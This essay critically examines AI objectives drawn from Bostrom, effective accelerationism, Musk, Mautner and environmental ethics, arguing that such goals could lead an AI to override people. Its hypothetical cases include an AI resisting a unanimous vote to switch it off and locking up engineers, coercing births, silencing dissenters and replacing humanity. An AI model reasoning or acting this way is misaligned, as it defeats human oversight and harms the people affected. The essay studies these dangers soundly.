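Although delaying expansion loses potential lives, Bostrom concludes that anyone who wants as many worthwhile lives as possible should put safety first. Galaxies last for billions of years, so a delay of a few decades loses a tiny part of the total, while extinction loses all of it. If the settled stars would last a billion years, a delay of *d* years loses *d*/10⁹ of the total. Raising the probability of success by one percentage point gains about 1/100 of it, so the two balance when *d* is 10 million years. On these numbers, delaying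 a century for safety would be worthwhile if it reduced the risk of failure by more than one in ten million. The Effective Altruism Forum's entry *Astronomical waste* notes that writers who use Bostrom's phrase today usually mean the lives lost if expansion fails, rather than the lives lost by delay.

The argument works only if value adds up across people, as it does on the total view, and future lives count roughly as much as present ones.

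Bostrom also considers the view that only people who exist now or will exist anyway matter. If nobody alive today will live to see the stars settled, extinction would cut about 40 years off each existing life, which would be terrible but on a similar scale to poverty and disease. But if there is even a 1% chance that people now alive could survive for billions of years, there is a reason to hurry, because they may die of old age before that becomes possible. This view can therefore favour speed, whereas concern for possible people favours patience.

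Bostrom's conclusion is less reassuring as an objective for an AI. By safety he means "the probability that colonization will eventually occur", and he wants to avoid disasters that destroy "Earth-originating intelligent life" or permanently curtail its potential. An AI built on Earth is Earth-originating intelligent life, so it could kill everyone, fill the supercluster with happy simulated minds, and still avoid disaster as he defines it.

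The AI would also have good reason to leave out biological people. By Bostrom's figures, the same resources could support 10³⁸ simulated people or 10²³ biological ones, which is 10¹⁵ simulated people for each biological person.

An AI whose objective is total welfare would have a reason to make these minds happy, but one whose objective is the number of lives would not. Bostrom assumes that their lives would be worth living, since a civilisation able to settle the supercluster could surely provide at least minimally good conditions. But it might not choose to, just as rich countries could easily afford to give their chickens better lives but don't.

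Over a billion years, the supercluster could support 10⁴⁵ simulated lives. A plan that killed all eight billion people now alive would therefore score higher if it raised the chance of settlement by one part in 10³⁴. Bostrom is working out the priorities of utilitarians, not recommending such a plan, and he says that a view with other moral elements might reach a different conclusion. An AI given only the total to maximise would lack those other elements.

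### Following the "will of the universe"

Effective accelerationists want to go faster. One of the movement's founding texts is a set of notes from 2022 by Beff Jezos, in *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*, a pseudonym of the physicist Guillaume Verdon. It has roughly this argument:

1. Matter tends to arrange itself so that it captures more free energy, meaning energy that can still do work, and turns it into entropy, a measure of how far energy has spread out and become useless.
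2. Life, intelligence and capitalism all grew out of this tendency, and each is better than the last at finding energy to use.
3. The universe therefore favours futures with larger and smarter civilisations.
4. People should follow this "will of the universe" and speed it up.

The last step doesn't follow from the others. *The predictive power of dissipative adaptation*, a forum essay on the physics behind e/acc, remarks that nature also had a strong tendency towards infant death, which people rightly resisted. A commenter on Jezos's notes imagines a doctor who declines to treat a woman's cancer because the universe wants the nitrogen in her body back. The essay adds that someone thrown out of an aeroplane cannot choose whether to obey gravity. If growth were inevitable like that, nobody would need to accelerate it. If people can slow it down, they need a reason not to, and the physics does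 not provide one.

Jezos could answer that civilisations that resist the tendency will lose to those that follow it. This is a better argument because it appeals to people's concern for their own survival. That concern gives a country a reason to keep up with its rivals or agree limits with them, but it gives nobody a reason to welcome a victory by machines. If machines are likely to outcompete people, self-interest is a reason to be careful about building them.

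The claim about physics is also weak. It comes from the physicist Jeremy England, who built on an earlier result about how likely a process is to run backwards:

P(forward) / P(reverse) = e^(Δ*S*),

where Δ*S* is the entropy that the process produces, in units that make it a plain number. On a billiard table without friction, the balls could retrace their paths just as easily as they made them. On a real table, friction turns their motion into heat, and the chance of that heat setting them moving again is effectively zero.

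England used this to compare two states that a system might end up in. Other things being equal, the system is more likely to reach the one that dissipates more energy. But it is also more likely to reach a state that is near thermal equilibrium, can be reached by a simple route, and dissipates about the same amount of energy whichever route the system takes. Living things are far from equilibrium and need a very complicated route, so these factors may well make them less likely. The essay finds no mistake in England's mathematics, but argues that nobody can work out which factor matters most without studying the chemistry in detail, after which they would hardly need the theory.

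A tree adds almost nothing to total dissipation. It turns sunlight into heat, but if it died, the same sunlight would warm the bare soil. Mercury, where nothing lives, takes in and gives off about as much solar energy as the Earth does. Another problem is that England's theory applies to systems driven from outside, as the Sun drives the Earth, and as far as anyone knows, nothing outside the universe is driving it.

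An AI that tried to maximise entropy would do best with black holes, which hold vastly more of it than all the stars. A black hole's entropy grows with the square of its mass, so adding matter to a large one produces an enormous amount. At Mautner's figure of two watts per kilogram, a kilogram of living person would produce about 8 × 10³⁷ units of entropy in five billion years. Dropping that kilogram into a black hole ten times as massive as the Sun would produce about 10⁴⁸, more than ten billion times as much, so the AI would have no use for people except as matter to add to black holes.

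Jezos would presumably reject that world. He wants civilisation to convert energy into "utility", but the notes never define the word and mostly use it for whatever helps an organism, company or civilisation obtain resources and grow. An AI maximising utility in that sense would build machines that collect energy to build more machines. The resulting civilisation need not include humans, since e/acc has "no particular allegiance to the biological substrate".

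The goal could also be met without anyone being conscious. Jezos dismisses the worry about "zombies", intelligent systems with no inner life, because he thinks conscious systems would outcompete them, but he gives no evidence for this. Natural selection tends to remove traits that use energy without bringing an advantage, which is why many cave fish have lost their eyes. If a system could plan just as well without feeling anything, competition would favour systems that saved energy by having no feelings. If feelings did help, the useful ones might include hunger and fear, as they do in animals.

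The notes' strongest argument is against central planning. Regulators work from simple models and incomplete information, so a society that tries many things at once will often adapt better than one that follows a plan. This is a respectable argument for markets, and it doesn't depend on thermodynamics. It also counts against giving one AI control of the universe to pursue one formula. But markets serve whoever can pay, so if machines earned nearly all the income, markets would mostly produce what machines needed.

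### What Musk wants to spread

Musk wants to spread several different things through space. When SpaceX bought his AI company xAI in February 2026, he described their joint mission as "scaling to make a sentient sun to understand the Universe" and carrying "the light of consciousness" to the stars (Gerut, 2026, *Elon Musk's SpaceX buys xAI in stunning deal valued at $1.25 trillion*). SpaceX's share filing three months later adds the aim of making life "multiplanetary" (quoted in Fortune, 2026).

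The merger statement also has a goal for energy. According to Universe Today's *Elon Musk Lays Out a New Vision of AI Satellites*, Musk called a million satellites a first step towards a Kardashev II civilisation, one that uses the full power of its star. Jim Cashel, who has written a book on satellite internet, called the number "essentially fantasy". Musk thinks factories on the Moon could later launch 500 to 1,000 terawatts of AI satellites a year. The Sun gives off about 380 trillion terawatts, so at the higher rate it would take nearly four billion years to use 1% of it. To reach 1% sooner, the factories would have to build more factories, and Musk writes of "self-growing bases" on the Moon.

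These aims lead to very different worlds if an AI maximises them one at a time:

| What the AI counts | World that scores highest | What people would be for |
|---|---|---|
| Planets with life | Hardy bacteria on every planet that can support them | Launching the bacteria, until machines can |
| Energy used | Collectors around every star, powering anything at all, even electric heaters | Nothing |
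| Intelligence | As much computing as the energy allows | Nothing, since other uses of the energy yield more |
| Consciousness | As many conscious minds as possible, each using as little energy as it can | Nothing, if simpler minds count equally |
| Understanding of the universe | Telescopes, experiments and minds to interpret them | Objects of study |

None of these worlds has to contain a happy person. Musk sometimes seems to have in mind a simple total of consciousness. Fortune (2024) quotes him saying in 2022 that people should have more children and probably also create digital consciousness, because "more thinking equals more consciousness". But a person kept awake by toothache is also thinking, so a larger total could include more suffering.

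Musk also speaks of maximising the scope of consciousness, by which he means the number of different types. This goal would stop an AI from making endless copies of one mind, but it would also give the AI a reason to create minds that suffer in ways nobody has suffered before, since terror is a different type of experience from boredom and there are many ways to be terrified.

### Whether a curious AI would keep people

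Musk believes that the goal of understanding the universe would protect humanity. He explained why in February 2026 to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel and John Collison, a co-founder of the payments company Stripe. His reasoning goes roughly as follows:

1. Understanding the universe takes intelligence, and probably consciousness.
2. An AI with this mission will therefore want to spread both as far as it can.
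3. It will also be curious about where humanity is going, because people are more interesting than rocks.
4. Getting rid of humanity would free very few resources.
5. The AI will therefore keep humanity and help it to expand.

Understanding requires some intelligence. Whether it also requires consciousness is an open question, and Musk says only that he thinks it does. But an AI that sought understanding would not necessarily spread intelligence everywhere. More intelligence would help while difficult problems remained. Once the AI understood everything it could, the goal of understanding would give it no further reason to spread minds, and one archive might be enough to preserve what it had learned.

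The claim about curiosity matters most for people. Patel objects that humans are also trying to understand the universe, yet they are not helping chimpanzees to spread. Musk replies that people could have exterminated chimpanzees but instead created protected areas for them. That is a fair answer if the aim is survival, but Musk wants human civilisation to expand, and chimpanzees in protected areas are not expanding.

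Being more interesting than rocks is also a low standard. Patel points out that the AI would compare people with whatever else it could make from the same resources. Musk answers that slightly more copies of the same robot would be less interesting than humanity. When Patel suggests that the AI could make a million varieties of robot, Musk says only that humans will not control something vastly more intelligent than they are.

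Even an AI fascinated by people might treat them badly. Historians find the Black Death more interesting than most uneventful years, and a scientist studying how societies respond to famine could learn a lot by causing one. The AI would also need only a sample of humanity to study, and it could learn more from several isolated populations under different conditions than from one free civilisation spread over many planets. It might even scan everyone and simulate human history, so that it could rerun the periods it found interesting.

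Musk's point about resources is much stronger. The Earth receives about one two-billionth of the Sun's light, so an AI that used all the rest would lose almost nothing by leaving us our share. Even a mild interest in humanity might be enough for the AI to spare us. But this holds only if people are worth more to the AI than the best other use of that light, since a maximiser does not give up resources just because the amount is small. It also holds only after the AI has left the Earth, because until then the planet's land, metals and power stations are nearly all it has.

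Musk also relies on honesty, arguing that an AI has to be rigorously truth-seeking to discover new physics, because a rocket with a design mistake blows up. Patel replies that Soviet and Nazi physicists made real discoveries, and that nobody should want a Nazi physicist to become more powerful because he is good at physics. Musk says that they were stuck in systems they may not have believed in. That may excuse some of them, but Patel's point still holds, because accurate beliefs about the world do not determine what anyone wants to do in it. An AI could also be right about the physics and lie to people about what it had done. Musk's answer is better tools for looking inside an AI and tracing its mistakes, which is sensible and would be just as useful with any other mission.

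He calls the mission the best goal he can think of, without claiming certainty, and says that trying is better than not trying. He also describes himself as "very pro-human" and plans to remind Grok, xAI's model, that humanity is its "daddy" and that it should expand human consciousness. This reminder probably does more for people than the rest of the argument, because it refers to them directly. If developers want an AI to value humanity, telling it to do so is safer than hoping it will reach that conclusion from an interest in the universe.

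### Worthy successors

Musk expects people to lose control but hopes they will come along, while Daniel Faggella, who founded the research company Emerj, does not think people have to come along. TechTarget's *A vision of an AI future that might not include humans* describes his idea of a "worthy successor" to humanity, and his podcast The Trajectory has a series on the kinds of posthuman intelligence that "deserve to steer the future beyond humanity". He judges a successor's worth mainly by what he calls potentia, the whole range of powers a living thing can use to keep itself going, and he also wants the successor to be conscious.

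The best argument for this view is that if early fish could have stopped evolution, there would be no music or mathematics, and most of us are glad they couldn't. Beff Jezos similarly argues that no higher form of intelligence would exist if every species had feared the ones that branched off from it. Perhaps an AI would one day be right to look back on us as we look back on early fish.

But people value music because of what it is like to hear and play it, and a larger range of powers does not guarantee such experiences. A tyrant who learns to read minds gains potentia and becomes worse for everyone else. If kindness limited what the successor could do, a maximiser of potentia would have a reason to leave it out. Requiring consciousness would rule out a zombie, but a conscious successor could still be miserable or cruel.

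Hiroshi Yamakawa, a Japanese AI researcher, calls a transition from biological to digital life a "life revolution". Digital life could survive in places that would kill biological organisms, and could redesign itself instead of waiting for evolution, so it is more likely to last and to spread beyond the Earth. Mautner would reject this because he does not count robots as alive. For someone who does, the argument gives a good reason to create digital life but hardly any reason for biological life to end, since life is more likely to survive in two forms than in one. Yamakawa has also proposed research into how people could live alongside superintelligence.

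Successionism, the view that it would be good for AI to take humanity's place, combines two claims that people can accept separately. The first is that AI should make the decisions. Someone might accept this because they want incorruptible officials, yet still want the country to be full of people. The second is that the experiences of machines can make the world good. The strong form of this claim is that a universe with happy machines and no humans could be better than any human future.

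Supporters appeal to the moral progress that extended concern to people of other races and then to animals. If a machine can be happy, it seems like prejudice to discount its happiness because it runs on silicon. That is a good argument for treating such machines well, but it doesn't show that they should replace us, because having the same rights as us wouldn't entitle them to take what we have.

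Critics also object to the search for one abstract quality that humans have and AI could have more of. One standard mathematical measure defines a text's complexity as the length of the shortest program that would produce it. A page of random letters is more complex by this measure than a page of *Hamlet*, so maximising complexity would fill the universe with noise. Intelligence seems to avoid this problem mainly because nobody has defined it well enough to work out what absurd result maximising it would produce. Defenders reply that they can want better successors without maximising anything. A person in fifty years might know an AI so wise and kind that she would rather leave the future to it than to her own descendants. She would not necessarily be mistaken, but her choice would not settle the question for other people.

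The research organisation Forethought published a more careful case in 2026 for handing decisions to AIs that pursue the good. Forethought answers the worry that the result might be alien to us by arguing that the future will probably be far from ideal anyway, and that human values will change greatly over long periods whatever we do. It also suggests a deal in which current values govern the space around us, while AIs use distant regions to produce as much value as possible.

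Such a deal would require little of either side. On Bostrom's figures, keeping the solar system for humanity would use one of the supercluster's 10¹³ stars. But if the AIs' values were a bad measure of the good, the AIs would still use the other stars to pursue the wrong things. They would also have to keep the agreement after they no longer needed anything from us, and an AI that simply maximised value would eventually have a reason to take our star too.

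### Suffering in digital minds

The researchers Kaj Sotala and Lukas Gloor argued in 2017 that a future could be much worse than extinction. They were concerned with suffering risks, outcomes with far more suffering than there has ever been on Earth. Someone who accepts longtermism, the view that improving the far future is a central moral priority, has as much reason to prevent such outcomes as to bring about good ones.

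Most of this suffering could be in computers. An AI might divide its work among billions of small programs that learn from something like pain, and the AI might have no reason to check whether they feel it. It might also simulate people to predict what they will do, and if the simulations were detailed enough, the people in them could suffer. An AI trying to understand the universe, as Musk wants, would have an obvious use for such simulations. It could simulate our future a billion times, including versions with nuclear wars, to find out where humanity is going.

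The large numbers that make space settlement attractive also apply to suffering. If only one in a billion billion of Bostrom's 10³⁸ simulated people were in agony, that would be 10²⁰ people, more than ten billion times as many as are alive now. On the total view, the good in the other lives may far outweigh this agony. Someone who rejects the Very Repugnant Conclusion, that enough barely good lives can outweigh any number of terrible ones, may disagree.

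One reply is that a powerful civilisation should produce much more happiness than suffering, because many people would create happy minds on purpose, while very few want suffering for its own sake. This is reasonable for a civilisation that cares about welfare. For an AI that pursues computing power or discoveries, both happiness and suffering would be by-products, so good intentions would not make happiness outweigh suffering.

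Another reply is that digital minds may not feel anything. If they don't, they cannot suffer, but they also cannot live the 10³⁸ happy lives that Bostrom counts. A supporter who dismisses the suffering for this reason therefore gives up nearly all of the case for filling the supercluster with computers.

Sotala and Gloor think superintelligence could also prevent suffering on a scale that people never could, for instance by stopping others from causing it, so they do not conclude that nobody should build it. People with very different values can agree that astronomical suffering would be bad, so they have good reason to cooperate on avoiding it. Bostrom told utilitarians to maximise the chance of settling space, but the risk of such suffering means that an expansion objective should not maximise that chance without also considering what the settlers' lives would be like.

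### War between colonies

The philosopher Émile Torres argued in 2018 that settling space would probably lead to catastrophic wars. Colonists on different worlds would change their bodies and minds to suit local conditions, and would eventually become different species with different values. No government could keep the peace among them, because a message takes more than four years to reach the nearest star and about 100,000 years to cross the galaxy. Each colony would know that the others might have terrible weapons, but couldn't be sure of their intentions. Attacking first might look like the safest choice, even to a colony that wanted peace. Torres concludes that people should delay settling space, and perhaps never do it.

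The same distances also make war less attractive. Gros's slow craft would take about 1,300 years to reach the nearest star, and an attacker would find little worth stealing there, since every system has its own sunlight and metals. A colony that had already spread to a hundred systems would be very hard to destroy, so an attacker would have to expect retaliation. But an object moving at almost the speed of light arrives only shortly after the light that would reveal it, so a defender would have little warning. Nobody knows whether attack or defence would have the advantage, and Torres's prediction depends heavily on this.

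A single AI could avoid the problem by sending the same objective with every probe. If all the copies aimed for the same state of the universe, they would have little reason to fight. But this would be a form of lock-in, since every copy would share any mistake in the objective and no colony would be left to try something else. Effective accelerationists would prefer variety and competition between colonies, which leaves room to correct mistakes but also creates the conditions that worry Torres.

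### If other civilisations already have rules

Musk's case for expansion assumes that humanity is the only consciousness in the universe until there is firm evidence of another. Fortune quotes him comparing humanity to a "tiny candle of consciousness" in a vast darkness. This assumption is a good reason to protect human consciousness, but it also makes expansion look harmless, since an AI that took every star would not be taking them from anyone.

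In the draft paper *AI Creation and the Cosmic Host*, Bostrom (2024) starts from the opposite assumption, that a "cosmic host" probably exists. This host is one or more beings whose preferences or agreements dominate at the largest scale, and it might consist of galactic civilisations, superintelligences, a god, or whoever is running our world if it is a simulation. The case doesn't depend on finding other civilisations nearby, because a universe that is infinite and much the same everywhere contains infinitely many advanced ones, even if we can never see them.

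Such beings might have developed norms, as countries have. Bostrom thinks we would have reason to respect them, partly out of self-interest and partly out of decency. If everyone else in a sleeping compartment has asked to keep the window open, you may have a moral reason to leave it open, even if you are strong enough to close it. A superintelligence might one day meet some of these beings. Even if it never did, distant civilisations might predict how it would behave and treat what it cares about accordingly. He therefore wants any superintelligence we build to be a good cosmic citizen that cooperates with others and uses only its fair share for its own purposes.

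An expansion objective fits this badly. Bostrom suggests that even approaching the host with a "hard maximizing mindset" might be wrong. He thinks others would find it easier to live with an AI whose goals could mostly be satisfied with limited resources. Most people would prefer one galaxy for certain to a 1% chance of a hundred. An AI whose score rises in proportion to the number of galaxies is indifferent between the two, and would take the gamble if the prize were 101 galaxies, so it would risk a war for a slightly larger expected share.

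Nobody knows what the host's norms are, or whether it has any. The host might consist of AIs that seized everything they could reach and expect newcomers to do the same. An AI that followed its own guesses about the host could justify almost anything, and people would have no way to check those guesses. Bostrom himself recommends humility and suggests keeping resources available until we know more.

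The host might not care much about humans either. Bostrom considers the possibility that it consists mostly of AIs that escaped their makers' control. If such AIs usually end up with the same goal, they might prefer ours to escape too. He also thinks the host would probably dislike delays that made us much less likely to ever build superintelligence, though it might accept a pause to make one safe. So an AI that was a good cosmic citizen could still be bad for the people who built it, unless its goal also included their survival.

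## Checking whether people could refuse: children, culture and shutdown

An AI could create a world full of happy people even though earlier generations had tried to prevent it. We can test whether an objective leaves room for refusal by imagining that people decline something it rewards. They might have no children, stay on land the AI would use for something else, abandon a custom or switch the AI off. The AI might change its plans in response, or it might treat their refusal only as an obstacle to get around.

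### When people choose not to have children

Mautner sometimes counts human-years instead of living mass. If a couple decides against having a child who would have lived for 80 years, an AI that maximises human-years loses those 80 years and all the years the child's descendants would have lived. If each person leaves one successor per generation on average, 1,000 generations of the line would have added 80,000 human-years.

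However many children people had, the AI would aim for more. On the total view, an extra life is "always worth the same amount no matter how many lives already exist" (Wilkinson, 2020, *In defense of fanaticism*).

Mautner says panbiotic ethics supports aiming for populations of trillions, and he thinks the asteroids could support 6 × 10¹⁵ people. If every couple had four surviving children, the population would double each generation and reach that number in about 20 generations, or 600 years. It would never reach it with two children per couple. An AI pursuing this goal would therefore need people to have large families for several centuries, although people in many countries now choose to have fewer than two children.

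The AI would probably start with incentives, because they meet little resistance. It could pay parents, provide free childcare and treat infertility. Many people would welcome this, and the choice would still be theirs. But some people would not want four children however much they were paid, so the next step would be to make the alternatives worse. The AI could tax childless adults, stop supplying contraceptives, or close girls' secondary schools, since women with more schooling tend to have fewer children. It would use force if people still refused and force would produce more human-years than it destroyed.

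Romania's communist government wanted a larger population, so from 1966 it banned most abortions, made contraceptives very hard to get and taxed childless adults. Births nearly doubled within a year, then fell again as people found ways round the rules. Thousands of women died after illegal abortions. An advanced AI could be much better at stopping people from getting round such rules.

The score could justify a lot of force. Reaching the full population one generation sooner would add 30 years with 6 × 10¹⁵ people alive, or 1.8 × 10¹⁷ human-years. That is about 280,000 times the human-years everyone now alive would live in total if each reached 80.

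This assumes that space habitats never lose anything. If they leak at the rate in Mautner's example, a constant population of 12 billion would use up the asteroids by the end of the Sun's present phase. The AI would have no reason to hurry and much less reason to want enormous families, but it would still have a reason to overrule people who wanted to stay at 8 billion.

Mautner expects that long space journeys may require artificial reproduction. With artificial wombs, the AI would not have to force anyone through a pregnancy, which would remove the worst of the coercion. But refusing to have children would no longer stop the AI from producing them. It could take cells from a hairbrush and have robots raise the children, so a woman who had decided against motherhood might learn that she had 10,000 children.

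Mautner does not propose compulsion. He writes that settling space will take large human collaborations, which require justice, peace, compassion and truth. But this makes justice valuable as a means to settling space, and an AI that could settle the asteroids without human collaborators would not need justice to do so.

### Whether there is a duty to have children

The total view only ranks outcomes, but it implies a duty to have children if we add that people must always bring about the best outcome they can. A couple would then do wrong by staying childless whenever the child's happiness would outweigh the burden on them and everyone else. Most people find this very hard to believe. Narveson answered that our duty to make people happy doesn't include a duty to create happy people.

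Defenders of the total view can reply that the duty would rarely apply. Raising a child takes years of work, reluctant parents may raise unhappy children, and many people could do more good by giving money to help children who already exist. These are good points today, but an advanced AI could change the facts behind them. The duty would return if robots did the work of childcare and nobody was poor.

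A stronger reply appeals to reproductive autonomy, the right to decide for oneself whether to have children. It accepts that another child might make the world better, but leaves the decision to the person whose body and life the child would take up. Most people think nobody may force a healthy woman to give a kidney to a stranger, even if he will die without it. A child who does not exist can hardly have a stronger claim to her womb than the stranger has to her kidney.

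Autonomy works as a side constraint, so it holds no matter how many lives are at stake. But a right over one's own body does not obviously stop an AI from creating people in artificial wombs. Incentives are also hard to distinguish from pressure. If the AI controlled all the jobs and food, a bonus for parents could leave childless people as badly off as a fine would.

Many philosophers also think that if a child would be miserable, that is a reason not to create her, but if she would be happy, that is no reason to create her. One explanation for this asymmetry is that a miserable child can complain about her life, but if a child who would have been happy is never conceived, there is nobody to complain about missing out.

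The asymmetry removes the duty to have children, but it can be dangerous as part of an AI's objective. Suppose 1,000 couples want a child, and 990 of the children would have good lives, scored at 80 each, and ten would have terrible lives, scored at −80 each. On the total view, these births add 78,400. If happy lives count for nothing and miserable ones count in full, the births score −800, so a maximiser would have a reason to prevent all of them. The parents' disappointment would count against doing so, but the AI would weigh it against the misery in every later generation and might sterilise everyone.

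In a milder version, happy lives can cancel out miserable ones but add nothing beyond that. The 1,000 births then score zero, so the AI has no reason to force or prevent them. This is the best result so far, but it depends on happiness outweighing misery, while a right to choose protects people whether or not it does.

### People who damage the whole

An AI told to protect nature might reduce the human population without breaking a rule against killing. *The Superorganism Model for Aligning AI* (peteroldani, 2025) describes a hypothetical AI that is told to protect biodiversity and introduces a drug with infertility as a side effect, which eventually leaves only a few people.

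Tom Regan's charge of "environmental fascism" concerns this kind of danger, because Callicott's argument for culling deer seemed to apply to people too. According to Peped's *Ethical Theories and the Environment*, several other critics thought this was enough to refute the theory.

Callicott's early view offered people very little protection. His essay *Animal Liberation* (1980) adopted Leopold's idea that humans should be a "plain member and citizen" of the land community instead of its conqueror. According to *Callicott's Leopoldean Land Ethic*, a set of teaching notes, a member's standing does not depend on how sophisticated its mind is. A person's ability to reason or love would therefore not raise her standing.

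Rarity would not protect her either, since there are more than 8 billion people. In *The Land Ethic*, an essay that shares its title with Leopold's, Callicott explains that conservationists as such do not worry about the death of individual plants and animals unless so few of a species remain that each one is vital to its survival. In 1980, Callicott suggested that there should perhaps be about twice as many humans as bears, allowing for differences in size, which would make nearly everyone now alive surplus.

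In *Reply*, Callicott calls Regan's charge of fascism "importunate" and thanks a reviewer for defending him against it. He has some reason to complain about the word, since he was not proposing a dictatorship, but complaining about it does not answer Regan's objection that the theory disregards the rights of individuals.

Callicott's real answer was his later, much more humane ranking of duties, which he stated in the 1990s as two rules. Duties to older and closer communities, such as the human one, take priority, but stronger interests can take priority over weaker ones. A hungry family may therefore drain a marsh to grow food, while an ancient forest can come before the jobs of the people who log it. Callicott had treated animal liberation and environmental ethics as incompatible in 1980, but in *‘Back Together Again’ Again* (1998) he calls them natural allies.

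His answer works less well for an AI, because the rule about closer communities depends on who is following it. A person's closest communities are her family and other people, but an AI has no family, and its closest community might be other AIs. To protect people, a developer would have to specify that humans come first, whatever the AI's own ties are.

Korecki raises the same danger for his own proposal. He admits that an argument from the biosphere's rights contains no ban on harming people, so an AI following it might kill humans because they destroy the biosphere. He replies that humans are an integral part of the biosphere, so a ban on harming the biosphere also forbids harming them.

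Whether this works depends on what counts as harm. Korecki first defines harming the biosphere, in the most general sense, as harming one of its constituents. That would protect people, but it would protect the malaria parasite just as much. His narrower definitions concern large-scale damage, so killing one person would not count as harming the biosphere. Killing everyone might even help it, since forests would grow back over farms and cities.

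The danger is greatest if a developer writes the rule as an amount of harm to minimise. If townspeople then refuse to leave a valley where the AI is trying to restore a wetland, the AI would treat their refusal as something to overcome.

Korecki's other argument starts from the assumption that AI should not harm humans. Keeping that as a separate rule would protect the town better than trying to derive it from the good of the biosphere.

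### Preserving or spreading a culture

Some people want AI to serve something that people create and pass on, such as a culture, a civilisation or a body of information. In a post submitted to the forum LessWrong, peteroldani argues that it should serve the "human superorganism", meaning society thought of as one living thing. LessWrong rejected the post as probably written by a language model, so it is weak evidence of what anyone believes, but it states the idea clearly. In this view, society consists of functions such as food distribution, education and waste disposal, not of people. The long-term goal is to increase society's freedom to act, by which peteroldani means its power to do things such as cure diseases and land on the moon.

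The post allows some refusal. People would vote on the outcomes the AI should aim for, and anyone could avoid monitoring by giving up responsibilities. But its definition of society weakens this protection, because machines that made things for one another and disposed of the waste could keep the superorganism alive with nobody in it. A person's freedom to refuse can also reduce society's freedom to act. For example, society cannot go to the moon if enough engineers would rather play with their children than build rockets.

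Another idea is to have AI collect and preserve information, on the grounds that living things do this. An AI with that goal would have a reason to stop a woman from burning her diaries or deleting her medical records. If she were dying, it would have a reason to scan her brain, whatever she wanted, because her memories would otherwise be lost. One refinement gives more weight to information that helps collect further information. The AI would then value an encyclopedia far above her family videos. This might protect her privacy, but it would give the AI no reason to keep the things she loved.

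Preserving or spreading a culture requires a way to measure how much of it exists. The simplest way is to count copies, which favours whatever takes the least space. A slogan might take up 100 bytes and a recording of an epic poem being performed a gigabyte. Ten million copies of the slogan would fit in the space of one recording, so an AI counting copies would fill its memory with slogans.

Counting members instead of texts favours cultures that people can't easily leave. Suppose two cultures have a million members each, and births increase both by 10% every generation. Then 10% of members leave the tolerant culture, but only 1% leave the strict one, which shuns anyone who leaves. After 20 generations, the tolerant culture has about 820,000 members and the strict one 5.5 million. An AI maximising membership would have a reason to copy the strict culture's rules.

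Something similar can happen without AI. In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, the economist Robin Hanson quotes the philosopher William MacAskill's view that the world comes to be "increasingly dominated by cultures with traits that encourage and enable entrenchment". A culture's spread is poor evidence that it is good to live in. The Shakers, an American Christian sect, required celibacy and have dwindled to a handful of members, while other religious groups have grown quickly through large families.

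Dissent would lower the AI's score. A woman who stops believing no longer counts as a member, and she may persuade her friends to leave. She may also stay and argue for reform, which could change the culture so much that it no longer matches the original. An AI that treats every change as a loss has to freeze the culture, while one that accepts any change as natural development can steer the culture towards whatever is easiest to spread.

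People can support a culture without any of this. A government can pay teachers of a dying language so that children who want to learn it can. Some of those children will grow up and speak another language at home. The government has still succeeded if its goal was to give them the option, but an AI that measures success by the number of speakers would count them as losses.

Mautner's ethics itself requires people to spread a culture. He writes that life-centred ethics "must be always propagated to secure our continued survival", because life will last only if people aim at its survival. He also calls self-extinction the ultimate evil. If life depends on people holding these beliefs, anyone who talks others out of them endangers all life, and an AI enforcing Mautner's view would have a reason to silence that person.

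Mautner does not propose this either, and his argument does not require it. To survive, people need to want to survive and take sensible precautions. They can do that as Buddhists, humanists or people with no particular philosophy. Spreading one doctrine to everyone might be more dangerous, because if it contained a mistake, there would be no outsiders to notice it.

### How a culture could become permanent

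Rulers have often tried to fix a society's values permanently. They have mostly failed because they died, their successors disagreed with them, or people rebelled. Even gradual drift is hard to prevent. If each generation has a 99% chance of passing on a value unchanged, the value has only a 37% chance of surviving 100 generations.

Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argued in a 2022 report on lock-in that advanced AI could remove these obstacles. An institution run by AI could store a detailed account of its values, perhaps including digital copies of the minds that wrote it. It could keep many copies of this account and use them to correct any that had changed. AI systems that shared its values could enforce its laws without joining a rebellion. They concluded that if most of the world's economic and military powers agreed to set up such an institution and gave it the means to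 defend itself, it could pursue its aims for millions of years, and perhaps trillions.

Keeping several copies of its constitution can help an institution preserve the correct text. Suppose it keeps nine copies, and a given line has a 1% chance of becoming corrupted in each copy between checks. If the errors are independent and the institution always restores the majority version, it loses the correct line only when at least five copies are corrupted at the same check, which has about a one in 80 million chance of happening each time. Errors with a common cause, such as a bug in the checking software, would be a bigger danger.

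Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone* compares this to a Supreme Court that could ask the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton what the American constitution meant. It also points out that death has always limited how long particular values could last, and that digital minds need not age. Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* argues that events fairly likely to happen within our lifetimes, such as the creation of AI-enforced institutions, could have extremely persistent effects.

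A culture-preserving objective would give an AI a reason to build such an institution. People could refuse it only while it was being built, so anyone born later would never have the chance.

Hanson objects that no power on Earth could keep its values fixed forever, because it would meet competition from alien civilisations in roughly a billion years. That may be right, but 33 million generations would live under that power first. His better point is that preventing one kind of lock-in could lead to another. According to Hanson, MacAskill wants a central power strong enough to stop change for a while and limit competition between values, so that no culture wins simply by being good at spreading. A power that strong could also entrench itself.

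### When people vote to switch the AI off

As Bostrom argued, an AI with almost any goal has some reason to avoid being switched off. Life-centred goals can make that reason overwhelming because the stakes are so large.

Mautner's rule that nothing finite can justify an infinite risk to all life gives an AI no way to choose, because almost every option carries some such risk. An obvious fix is to choose the option with the lowest chance that all life ends, and to use other considerations only to break ties.

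Suppose an AI with the repaired rule protects the Earth from asteroids and epidemics, and all 8 billion people vote to switch it off. It estimates that switching it off would add one in a trillion trillion to the chance that all life ends, so it would stay on. If locking up the engineers who could reach the switch lowered that chance a little further, it would do that too. The vote would make a difference only if the risk were exactly the same with the AI on or off.

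Finite stakes can have almost the same effect. The life the asteroids could support is worth 3 × 10³⁰ kilogram-years on Mautner's BIOTA measure. The 8 billion people now alive are worth 3.2 × 10¹³ kilogram-years, assuming each weighs 50 kg and has 80 years left to live. An AI maximising BIOTA would therefore kill them all if doing so raised the chance of filling the asteroids with life by more than about one in 10¹⁷.

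Suppose the developers add a penalty that makes overruling someone a million times as bad as losing all the kilogram-years she has left. The AI would still overrule everyone for an improvement of about one part in 10¹¹. It might well believe that staying switched on made at least that much difference.

An AI with these objectives would choose whichever option it guessed was slightly safer, even if it had good reason to doubt its calculations. Such tiny probabilities may be impossible to estimate, and the AI might be wrong about what keeps life safe, in which case switching it off would reduce the danger. Whether people kept control would still depend on its guess about the eleventh or seventeenth decimal place.

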